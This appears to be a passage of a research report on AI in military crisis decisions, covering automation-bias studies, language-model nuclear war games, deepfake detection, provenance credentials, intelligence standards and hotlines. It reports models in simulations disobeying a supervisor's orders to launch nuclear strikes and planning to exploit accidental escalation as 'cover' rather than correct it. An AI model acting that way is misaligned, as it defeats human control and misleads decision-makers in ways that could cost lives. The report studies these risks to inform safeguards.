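But the curve measures reliance on the advice, which is not always a mistake. A switch counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Respondents got only 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to follow the advice.

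Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, counted the mistakes separately. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

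Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also volunteers and not yet officers. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The officers who read the report on the Chinese ship in 2026 had no information about how extensively the chatbot behind it had been tested.

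Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is probably inflated. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 702 civilians with five easy rounds each should have produced about

$$702 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 1{,}560$$

such trials. The reported total is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds where the AI simply agreed with a correct first answer. Anyone who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

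*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), provides better evidence of distrust. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They were reluctant to follow its advice, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Showing them the reasons for a recommendation made them less reluctant and led to more thoughtful judgements.

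People may behave more carefully when researchers are watching. The Israeli paper mentions reports that operators of Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza, approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, testing individual operators would miss the main problem, because a commander can order a whole unit to accept weaker evidence.

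Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with different features. The officers said they would trust AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to humans and had international oversight. Their answers may differ from how they would act in a real crisis.

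None of these studies rules out automation bias in a real crisis. On the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the advice against the picture in front of them, which an analyst reading a chatbot's answer often cannot do. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Users may therefore be more likely to miss an error from a tool that has been right for months.

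### Language models as national leaders

In the best-known early war game, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the governments of invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the game as a simulated 14-day crisis in which the models responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

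Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. They also failed to reproduce the effect of different kinds of players. The models in both studies are several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

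*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed games so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 possible actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

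At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The percentages in the table count both sides when a model played itself.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
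| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% (once) | 14% (twice) |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a less severe action it had chosen. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

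The accident rule is the part of the game closest to a mistaken trigger. When a side took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that side knew the escalation was accidental, and to the opponent it looked deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. A model could have used its next public statement to explain the accident, but in several of the passages Payne quotes, it planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude wrote that an accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. A government that received such advice might miss its best chance to correct the other side's mistake.

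The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to attacks. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly.

The rules explain some of this. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, so a concession usually meant losing territory. Some players received prompts stating that "this opportunity may not come again", and the prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of risk. Payne replies that the models played both roles and kept their distinct styles in each. His reply is a good explanation of the differences between models, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded compromise.

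The deadlines also differed from the time pressure of a real alarm. A model with a deadline was told on which turn the game would end and that a side still behind then would lose for good, but it had no less time to check a warning. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario.

### Advisers, prompts and missing stakes

How models behave as advisers matters more than how they behave as leaders, because no government is known to plan on putting one in charge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

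Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also in this study, so a model that looks reckless as a leader can look fairly cautious as an adviser.

Part of that contrast comes from the way the two studies count. Jensen and colleagues give a rate per answer and Payne a rate per game, and Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in

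$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

of games. That is still well below the 64% to 86% in Payne's games, so the role, the rules or the pressure of an opponent must account for the rest.

The advice also varied from run to run. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not see. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

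Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. That study presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked about a strike directly. Launching was always the winning move in the game, so a launch could reflect competent play as much as aggression.

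Games also lack real stakes. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but neither models nor human players have family at risk in a game. The missing stakes could lead to either more or less escalation than in a real crisis, because real leaders also face pressures to attack that games leave out, such as Lyndon Johnson's coming election in 1964.

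These experiments are therefore a poor way to estimate how often a real crisis would escalate. They are more useful for finding faults in a model before anyone relies on it, such as advice that changes from one run to the next. Newer models have since overtaken all those Payne tested, and there is no known rerun of the same game with them.

### Synthetic foresight

Some scholars worry about how the results of such games will affect planners. They use the term *synthetic foresight* for AI-generated simulations of the future that people begin to treat as predictions. Military planners have always imagined unlikely disasters in order to prepare for them, but a language model can produce hundreds of these scenarios in an afternoon, each with a plausible story and perhaps a probability.

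Planners who keep reading about nuclear war in simulations may start to consider it a normal outcome. A model may also explain an ambiguous troop movement as part of an opponent's plan that nobody has evidence for. If both sides then prepare for what their simulations predict, each will take the other's preparations as confirmation. The KGB's RYaN programme similarly treated its own reports as confirmation of the threat.

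A simulation based on public history would give much the same result whether or not the opponent was preparing to attack this week. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and by Bayes' rule it should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability of an attack. A planner who mistook Payne's games for forecasts would expect nuclear weapons to be used in almost every crisis between nuclear powers, although no such crisis since 1945 has ended that way.

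So far, the case that synthetic foresight is dangerous rests on theory and invented scenarios. A 2024 crisis game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, provides a little evidence against it, because leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Payne also argues that simulations could be valuable for studying crises if researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. Such a simulation might show planners a peaceful option they had missed.

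Researchers could test the worry cheaply by asking planners to estimate the probability of war in a crisis, showing half of them a set of violent simulated futures and the other half a mixed set, and then asking again. If the two groups' estimates diverged, the simulations would have influenced the planners without providing any new facts.

### The missing test with false evidence

No published experiment seems to have given officials or officers a false AI-generated report in a crisis and measured whether they used force. Existing war games mostly leave out this problem. In Payne's games, each side always learned correctly what the other had done, though not whether it was an accident. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models on military decisions, acknowledges that it does not simulate uncertain information.

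The closest human experiment is The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt. They tested students and policy professionals from Washington in late 2021, according to Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security. The player acts as the US president when warning systems report incoming missiles. The player has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works.

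Kütt told the Guardian that most people in the simulation chose to escalate and very few chose not to respond, as quoted in VirtualUncle's *You have full control of the United States’ arsenal of nuclear weaponry*. Weiner added that players wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. This suggests that many people would act on a doubtful warning. But Weiner and Kütt were studying which options and information people consider important, not whether they can tell a true warning from a false one. The simulation also did not involve AI.

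Other experiments have studied the general public. Justwan and colleagues' survey experiments on Russian falsehoods measured support for sanctions and aid, not a decision to attack. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video of an international scenario with written versions, and the video did not provoke the strongest emotions. This is reason to doubt that a fake video will always have more effect than a fake document, although the video presented the scenario itself and was not a forgery for people to detect.

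A proper test would put officers or officials in a crisis and give them a report that the other side is, say, moving nuclear warheads to its missile bases. The researchers would vary a few things at random:

- whether the report is true
- whether its label names an AI, a human analyst or nobody as the author
- whether a second report is independent or a copy of the first
- whether players have five minutes or an hour

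Players could attack, raise the alert level, ask for satellite pictures, call the other government or wait. The researchers would count both attacks based on false reports and failures to respond to true ones, since a label that made people ignore every warning would be no improvement. The results would show whether players notice a copied source, and whether they use extra time to check or only to prepare the attack.

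The main obstacle is finding enough players. Suppose 30% of them attack on a false report with no label, and a label reduces that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

players in each group, or 580 altogether. If teams of five decided together, as advisers and leaders do, the total would be 2,900. The West Point study recruited 236 cadets by offering a small bonus on their course marks, and busy senior officers are much harder to recruit. The Israeli experiments, with 2,015 military personnel, show that an armed force can provide such numbers if it wants the answer.

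Researchers could first run a version of the test on language models. This would require only a small change to Payne's game, so that one side occasionally receives a false report of an attack.

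## Checking images and intelligence reports before acting

An officer who doubts a video can examine the file for signs of forgery, look up its recorded history, or compare it with other evidence. Someone who doubts an intelligence report has to find out what its claims are based on, as officials did just in time in the case of the Chinese ship. These checks help only if someone has to act on the result. Before the invasion of Iraq, inspectors showed that the Niger papers were forged, but the invasion went ahead.

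### How well people and software spot fakes

People are poor at telling AI-generated videos from real ones. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos. They judged 60% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 79% of the fakes generated from a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They also mistook about a third of the real footage for AI. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were right 54% of the time when judging still pictures chosen to be difficult.

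Expertise seems to help less than one would expect in spotting fakes. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge whether 22 clips were real or fake. They were right 54.7% of the time, about the same as if they had called every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students.

The same study tested 18 detection programs on 10,000 videos, including crime and wartime footage, after compressing the files as social networks do. When each program was set to wrongly flag 1% of the real videos, the best, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. Only one other program caught more than 4%.

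An alarm from WaveRep would still be useful evidence. It flags about 14% of fake videos and 1% of real ones, so an alarm would raise the chance that a video is fake from 50% to 93%. Without an alarm, the chance would fall only to about 46%, but an officer in a hurry could easily take the lack of an alarm as proof that the video is genuine. Some programs catch more fakes but raise many more false alarms. One called D3 caught 74% of the fakes at its normal setting but also flagged 44% of the real videos.

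Liu and colleagues tested only programs that anyone can download, and companies or intelligence agencies may have better ones. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report that on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, the leading commercial detector was right 82% of the time and three open-source ones were right between 61% and 69% of the time. They raised one of the open-source methods to 81% just by choosing better settings. Video generators have improved a good deal since 2024, though.

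Advertisements and older papers report much higher scores. Detectors have scored over 97% on some earlier test collections, partly because the real and generated videos differed in accidental ways, such as frame rate. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts. A military buyer should therefore ask how a detector performs on fakes from generators not in its training data.

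### Compression and re-filming

Many detectors look for faint patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels. Social networks re-encode each upload to make the file smaller, which discards fine detail and often these patterns too. Liu and colleagues measured the effect using AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real video. After five re-encodings, the AUC of one detector, WaveRep, fell from 0.93 to close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

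Some methods withstand compression but have other weaknesses. The detector in *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) analyses how things move between frames, and stronger compression lowered its AUC only from 0.85 to 0.84. In a small pilot of 32 video pairs, however, its motion measure dropped from 0.84 to 0.50 when the frame rate fell from 30 to 10 per second. A forger who knew that an agency used this detector could exploit the weakness by removing frames.

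Filming a screen or scanning a print can do even more damage. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 20,000 real and AI-generated pictures, many of them of war and disasters. They shared each picture two to six times on platforms such as Telegram and X. Separately, they printed, projected or displayed the pictures and then scanned or photographed the result. The table gives the share of AI-generated pictures that four of the detectors caught.

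| Detector | Original file | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| DNF | 91% | 91% | under 0.1% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |

AIDE held up best, probably because it also analyzes what the picture shows, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real originals. The researchers had tuned most of the detectors on part of the same collection, so those detectors would probably do worse on unfamiliar fakes. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that a general-purpose vision model with a simple classifier on top was about 72% accurate on the same kinds of degraded picture.

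Re-filmed fakes already circulate. *Through the Lens* (2025) mentions a phone recording of a fake news broadcast in which a presenter said that President Macron had rescheduled a visit because of an assassination attempt. A detector can process such a clip in seconds or minutes. Finding the earliest and least damaged copy takes longer but is often more useful.

### How a C2PA credential works

The main open standard for provenance records is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies formed in 2021. For a photograph, the process works like this:

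1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model.
2. It calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the contents of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. It combines the facts and the hash into a statement and signs this with a *private key*, a secret number stored in the camera. It adds a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is. An independent server can also add a time stamp.
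4. If a newspaper crops the picture, its editing software adds a second signed record that describes the change and refers back to the first.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and confirms that the certificate is from a trusted authority that has not revoked it.

The last step takes about a second. If someone has altered the picture without recording the change, the hashes no longer match.

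A missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures have none. Many cameras do not create credentials, screenshots do not preserve them, and a witness filming soldiers may delete them to avoid arrest. Social networks often remove them too. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Suppose that 5% of genuine war videos reach an analyst with a credential and no fakes do. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers a 50% chance that a video is genuine to about 49%.

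A valid credential shows that a specific key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not show whether the scene was staged. If the Gestapo had used a C2PA camera in 1939 to photograph its dead prisoners in Polish uniforms, the credentials would have been valid. A forger can also get a valid credential by using such a camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

Signing can also go wrong. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. C2PA has no accuracy rate like those for detectors, because the mathematics is sound and the uncertainty is about who holds the keys and what they photographed. To rely on signed images in a dispute, two governments would each have to trust the other's cameras.

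### Matching a video to a place and a date

Investigators can also check a video against other records. In July 2018 a video spread online showing men in uniform leading away two women and two small children and shooting them. Cameroon's government dismissed as fake news the reports that its soldiers were responsible. Journalists at BBC Africa Eye then worked out where and when the killings had happened and published their findings that September as *Anatomy of a Killing*.

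The investigators started with the outline of a mountain ridge behind the group. A Cameroonian source suggested looking near Zelevet, a town close to the Nigerian border, and a computer model of the terrain there had the same outline. They then matched tracks, trees and buildings in the video to satellite pictures. The buildings had stood in that arrangement only between November 2014 and February 2016. A footpath in the video appeared on satellite pictures only in the hot, dry months from January to April.

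The shadows narrowed the date further. For an upright person on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, α, follows from

$$\tan \alpha = \frac{\text{height}}{\text{shadow length}}$$

If a man 1.75 metres tall casts a one-metre shadow, the sun is about 60 degrees above the horizon. The direction of the shadow gives the sun's compass bearing. For a known place, the angle and bearing together fix the time of day and narrow the date to two possible periods in the year, because the sun follows the same path moving north as it does moving back south. The BBC arrived at a date between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The shadows also fit dates in September, but the footpath ruled those out.

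The government had by then announced the arrest of seven soldiers. In 2020 a military court sentenced four of them to ten years in prison and a fifth to two. Such confirmation is rare, and nobody knows how often investigations of this kind are wrong, because groups mostly publish the cases they solve.

The method is strong because a forger must get the ridge, the buildings, the path and the sun's position right at once. That is becoming easier, because an image generator can start from a real photograph of a place, and software can calculate correct shadows for any date.

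For large explosions, investigators can also use instruments installed for other purposes. Norwegian seismologists recorded signs of an explosion near the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine at 2:54 a.m. on 6 June 2023, the night it collapsed. The recording was good evidence of when something exploded, but not of who caused it.

The BBC investigation took about ten weeks, but simple cases, such as a fake that reuses an old press conference, take hours. A satellite may not pass over the area until the next day, and cloud may then block its view. A recording of a general's voice has no ridge or shadow to check, so investigators would need to know where the general was and who else heard the order.

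### What Directives 203 and 206 require

Written intelligence needs its own rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for analysis in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (current version 2015). The directive defines a seven-step probability scale on which "unlikely" means 20–45% and "likely" means 55–80%. Under this scale, Heuer's analyst would have had to call the end of the cease-fire unlikely, and the colleague would have noticed that they disagreed.

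Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, and may not state both in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on the evidence for the judgement. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The 2002 Iraq estimate expressed "high confidence" without properly explaining the basis for that confidence.

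Under Directive 203, analysts should also assess other plausible explanations, particularly where an unlikely event would have serious results, and list signs that would make each explanation more or less likely. A report on the Chinese ship should have included the possibility that the cargo was ordinary industrial machinery, and listed the measurements that would distinguish a centrifuge part from a pump part.

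Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the evidence behind each claim. Analysts must add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, with enough detail for a reader to find the source. They should cite the most original version available, so that three summaries of one intercept lead to the same entry and circular reporting is easier to spot. They must describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access, motives or age. The directive also encourages a short summary of which sources support or contradict each other.

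These rules would have exposed several of the errors over Iraq and probably the one about the ship, but they have two large gaps. Directive 206 applies only to types of report that agencies have put on a central list, which may not include urgent reports from a military command. In a crisis, agencies may also send out a report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days, by which time a commander may have boarded the ship or bombed the base.

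ODNI has to review samples of reports against Directive 203 and send the findings to Congress. No public figures seem to show whether reports that follow the directive's standards are right more often.

### Labels, links and a second reader

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires intelligence agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, and suggests using a watermark. Agencies can leave the notice out for operational or security reasons, and the requirement does not cover free public chatbots that anyone can use on the same terms. The directive also relies on the revoked Memorandum 25, so it is uncertain how much force it still has.

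A separate standard from December 2024 covers the citation of public and commercial information, and Federal News Network reports that it also covers generative AI. According to Pangea Research, a small firm that has published a guide to the standard, analysts have to give enough detail for readers to judge what the AI contributed, including the model version and the wording of the prompt. Readers of the ship report would therefore have seen the analyst's question.

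Labeling intelligence reports as AI-assisted may soon be of little use, because readers will stop noticing the label when nearly every report has it. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects AI in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. It would be more useful to mark the individual sentences that AI wrote and no person has yet checked.

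Linking each claim to its source material would help more. A reader could click on "centrifuge parts" and open the line of the manifest it came from. Directive 505 already calls for agencies to keep AI output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable. But a language model can cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support, so someone still has to read the source.

A second person should read the evidence before any use of force, because one reader can miss errors. Suppose each reader misses 30% of errors. If the two work independently, 9% of errors get past both. If the second reader starts from the first one's conclusion, and so misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, 24% get past both. The second reader should see the raw material before the report, know the subject well enough to recognise, for example, a centrifuge part, and be able to stop the operation.

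Checking images and intelligence reports before acting is a stricter requirement than human control over weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. A commander could meet such a requirement by approving a strike based on a false report that nobody had checked.

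Software could do some of the second reader's work. Ellis said the CIA's AI tools would compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. Such tools could easily find a missing source or a banned phrase. They are less likely to detect a mistake about the cargo, especially if the same model wrote the draft, because it may repeat its own error.

### When a commander can afford to wait

These checks take time, and a commander may object that there is none. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Late intelligence can also be useless, which is why Directive 203 lists timeliness among its standards.

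Whether a check is worth the delay depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence is false, and *c* the chance that the check would expose it if so. *H* is the harm from acting on false evidence, and *D* is the cost of the delay if the evidence is true. Checking first is better when

$$p \times c \times H > (1-p) \times D$$

For a ship like the one in 2026, the earlier illustrative figure of a 33% chance that a flagged cargo contains nuclear components gives a *p* of 0.67. If an engineer who read the manifest would catch 90% of errors, checking is worthwhile unless the delay would do more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistaken boarding.

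| Decision | Time usually available | Checks that fit | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding a ship | Hours to days | Specialist reads the manifest; second reader checks the intercepts | The ship may reach port, or the crew may dump the cargo |
| Retaliating for an attack | Hours to days | Search for wreckage; original intercepts; satellite pictures | Targets may move; leaders may look weak |
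| Answering a missile warning | Minutes | Comparison of satellites, radars and known tests | Missiles on land may be lost before launch |

Waiting does the least harm in the case of the ship, because aircraft can follow it in the meantime. The navy would need to act early only if the ship were about to enter a hostile port.

Retaliation is harder to delay because political pressure builds quickly, and a leader who waits may seem to doubt the military. Mobile launchers may also move from where satellites last found them. But a reprisal punishes an attack that is already over, so it can usually wait a day, as it could have in the Gulf of Tonkin. Forces can raise their defences in the meantime in case of a second attack. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile, however, have to defend themselves based on what their own sensors show, and no rule requiring a second reader should apply to them.

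A fixed waiting period would have its own problems. A smuggler who knew that the navy always took 24 hours could plan a route around it, and an enemy could release dozens of fakes to keep the analysts busy. A better rule would require particular checks and let the operation start as soon as they are complete. A commander who skipped a check in an emergency would have to give the reason in writing at the time.

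The formula gives an even stronger case for checking a missile warning on a quiet day, when the alarm is almost certainly false. But *c* is very small if the officers on duty have only a few minutes and have to invent the check themselves. They cannot interview a source or wait for a satellite to pass in that time, so the procedure for comparing the warning with other sensors and known tests has to be ready beforehand. If a government still cannot tell whether the attack is real when time runs out, it can wait for the first explosion only if enough of its weapons, such as those on submarines at sea, would survive an attack.

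## Hotlines and agreements for crises

A government that has only minutes to check a warning may get the quickest answer by asking the other side. Russian officers know better than any American analyst whether Russia has launched a missile. Several pairs of rival states have set up *hotlines*, permanent direct links for such questions, and have agreed on what they must tell each other without being asked.

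### The text line of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Two days later, Khrushchev had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Radio Moscow, partly because a broadcast was faster than diplomatic channels.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It connected two teleprinter terminals, which print what an operator types at the other end, rather than the red telephones of legend. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

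The designers had good reasons to choose text over speech. A live interpreter can mistranslate a word, and a tired or angry leader can say something rash. On the teleprinter, each side wrote in its own language and the receiver's translators worked from the exact words. Leaders could consult advisers before replying, and both capitals kept a record. The link has since moved to satellites and then to email, but it still carries text.

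### Accident notices and risk reduction centres

The hotline did not oblige anyone to use it. In September 1971 the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that did. Each had to notify the other immediately in two situations, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems

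They also had to announce planned launches of missiles that would leave their territory in the other's direction. The weak point is the condition about risk, because each side decides for itself whether an event meets it. Officers who dismiss a false alarm within ten minutes can reasonably conclude that they have nothing to report, even though the other side may have seen their bombers start their engines.

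Most information that prevents misunderstandings is too routine to need a president's attention. It goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in September 1987 and opened the following April. Duty staff in Washington and Moscow exchange notices in fixed formats around the clock. For example, a notice of a missile test gives the launch area and planned date, and a 1988 agreement requires it to arrive at least 24 hours before the launch of a long-range missile. Because the notices are routine, sending one does not look like panic or weakness. But each notice still has to reach the officers watching the radar, and the notice of Norway's 1995 rocket launch apparently did not.

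### The India–Pakistan military line

Since their 1971 war, India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations, the generals who run day-to-day operations. The two offices normally speak every week, mostly about shooting across the line that divides Kashmir. Unlike diplomats, these officers can give orders to the units involved.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Hotlines exist for such accidents, but Pakistan complained that India had not warned it. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it publicly. The missile hit nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. During a crisis, Pakistani officers might have had to guess whether more missiles were coming.

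The line worked better on 10 May 2025, when the Pakistani general telephoned his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time that day. Fake videos were spreading in both countries, but the two generals could ask each other directly what they wanted. The line's role in the ceasefire is disputed. Trump said the United States had brokered it, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. India also said that it had used the same line on 7 May to try to explain its first strikes, but Pakistan had rebuffed it.

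### The *Liberty* in 1967 and the balloon in 2023

The clearest success of the Washington–Moscow link came during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Sinai coast and killed 34 of its crew. The United States sent carrier aircraft to help. Egypt had already falsely accused the Americans of joining Israel's air attacks, and Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so the aircraft could easily have looked like proof that the accusation was true.

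President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform the others concerned. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Johnson gave the facts in time, and Soviet crews could check them by watching where the aircraft went, though nobody can prove that the Soviet Union would otherwise have reacted badly.

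On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Lloyd Austin, then the US defense secretary, immediately requested a secure call with China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two militaries had agreed on a telephone link in 2008, so a lack of equipment did not prevent the call. Chinese leaders may have wanted to show anger, or may not yet have decided what Wei should say.

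No fighting followed, because the balloon was already down and no urgent decisions remained. If an American and a Chinese aircraft had collided that day, the same refusal could have left both sides relying on whatever evidence they had, including forgeries posted online.

### American and Chinese agreements, 2024–2025

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. China's readout contained the same commitment. It was a political statement, with no inspections or definition of control. It covered only the final decision, not any AI-produced warnings or advice behind it.

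After meeting China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, Pete Hegseth announced on 1 November 2025 that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. On paper, the two militaries already had the 2008 telephone link and rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which they had agreed on in 2014 and 2015.

A working group is the part of this structure that demonstrably operates. Officials from the Pentagon and the Chinese military met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 for its annual session, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly. Such meetings let officers learn whom to call and what the other side expects, but a group that meets once a year cannot answer urgent questions as they arise.

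### The September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries held more talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

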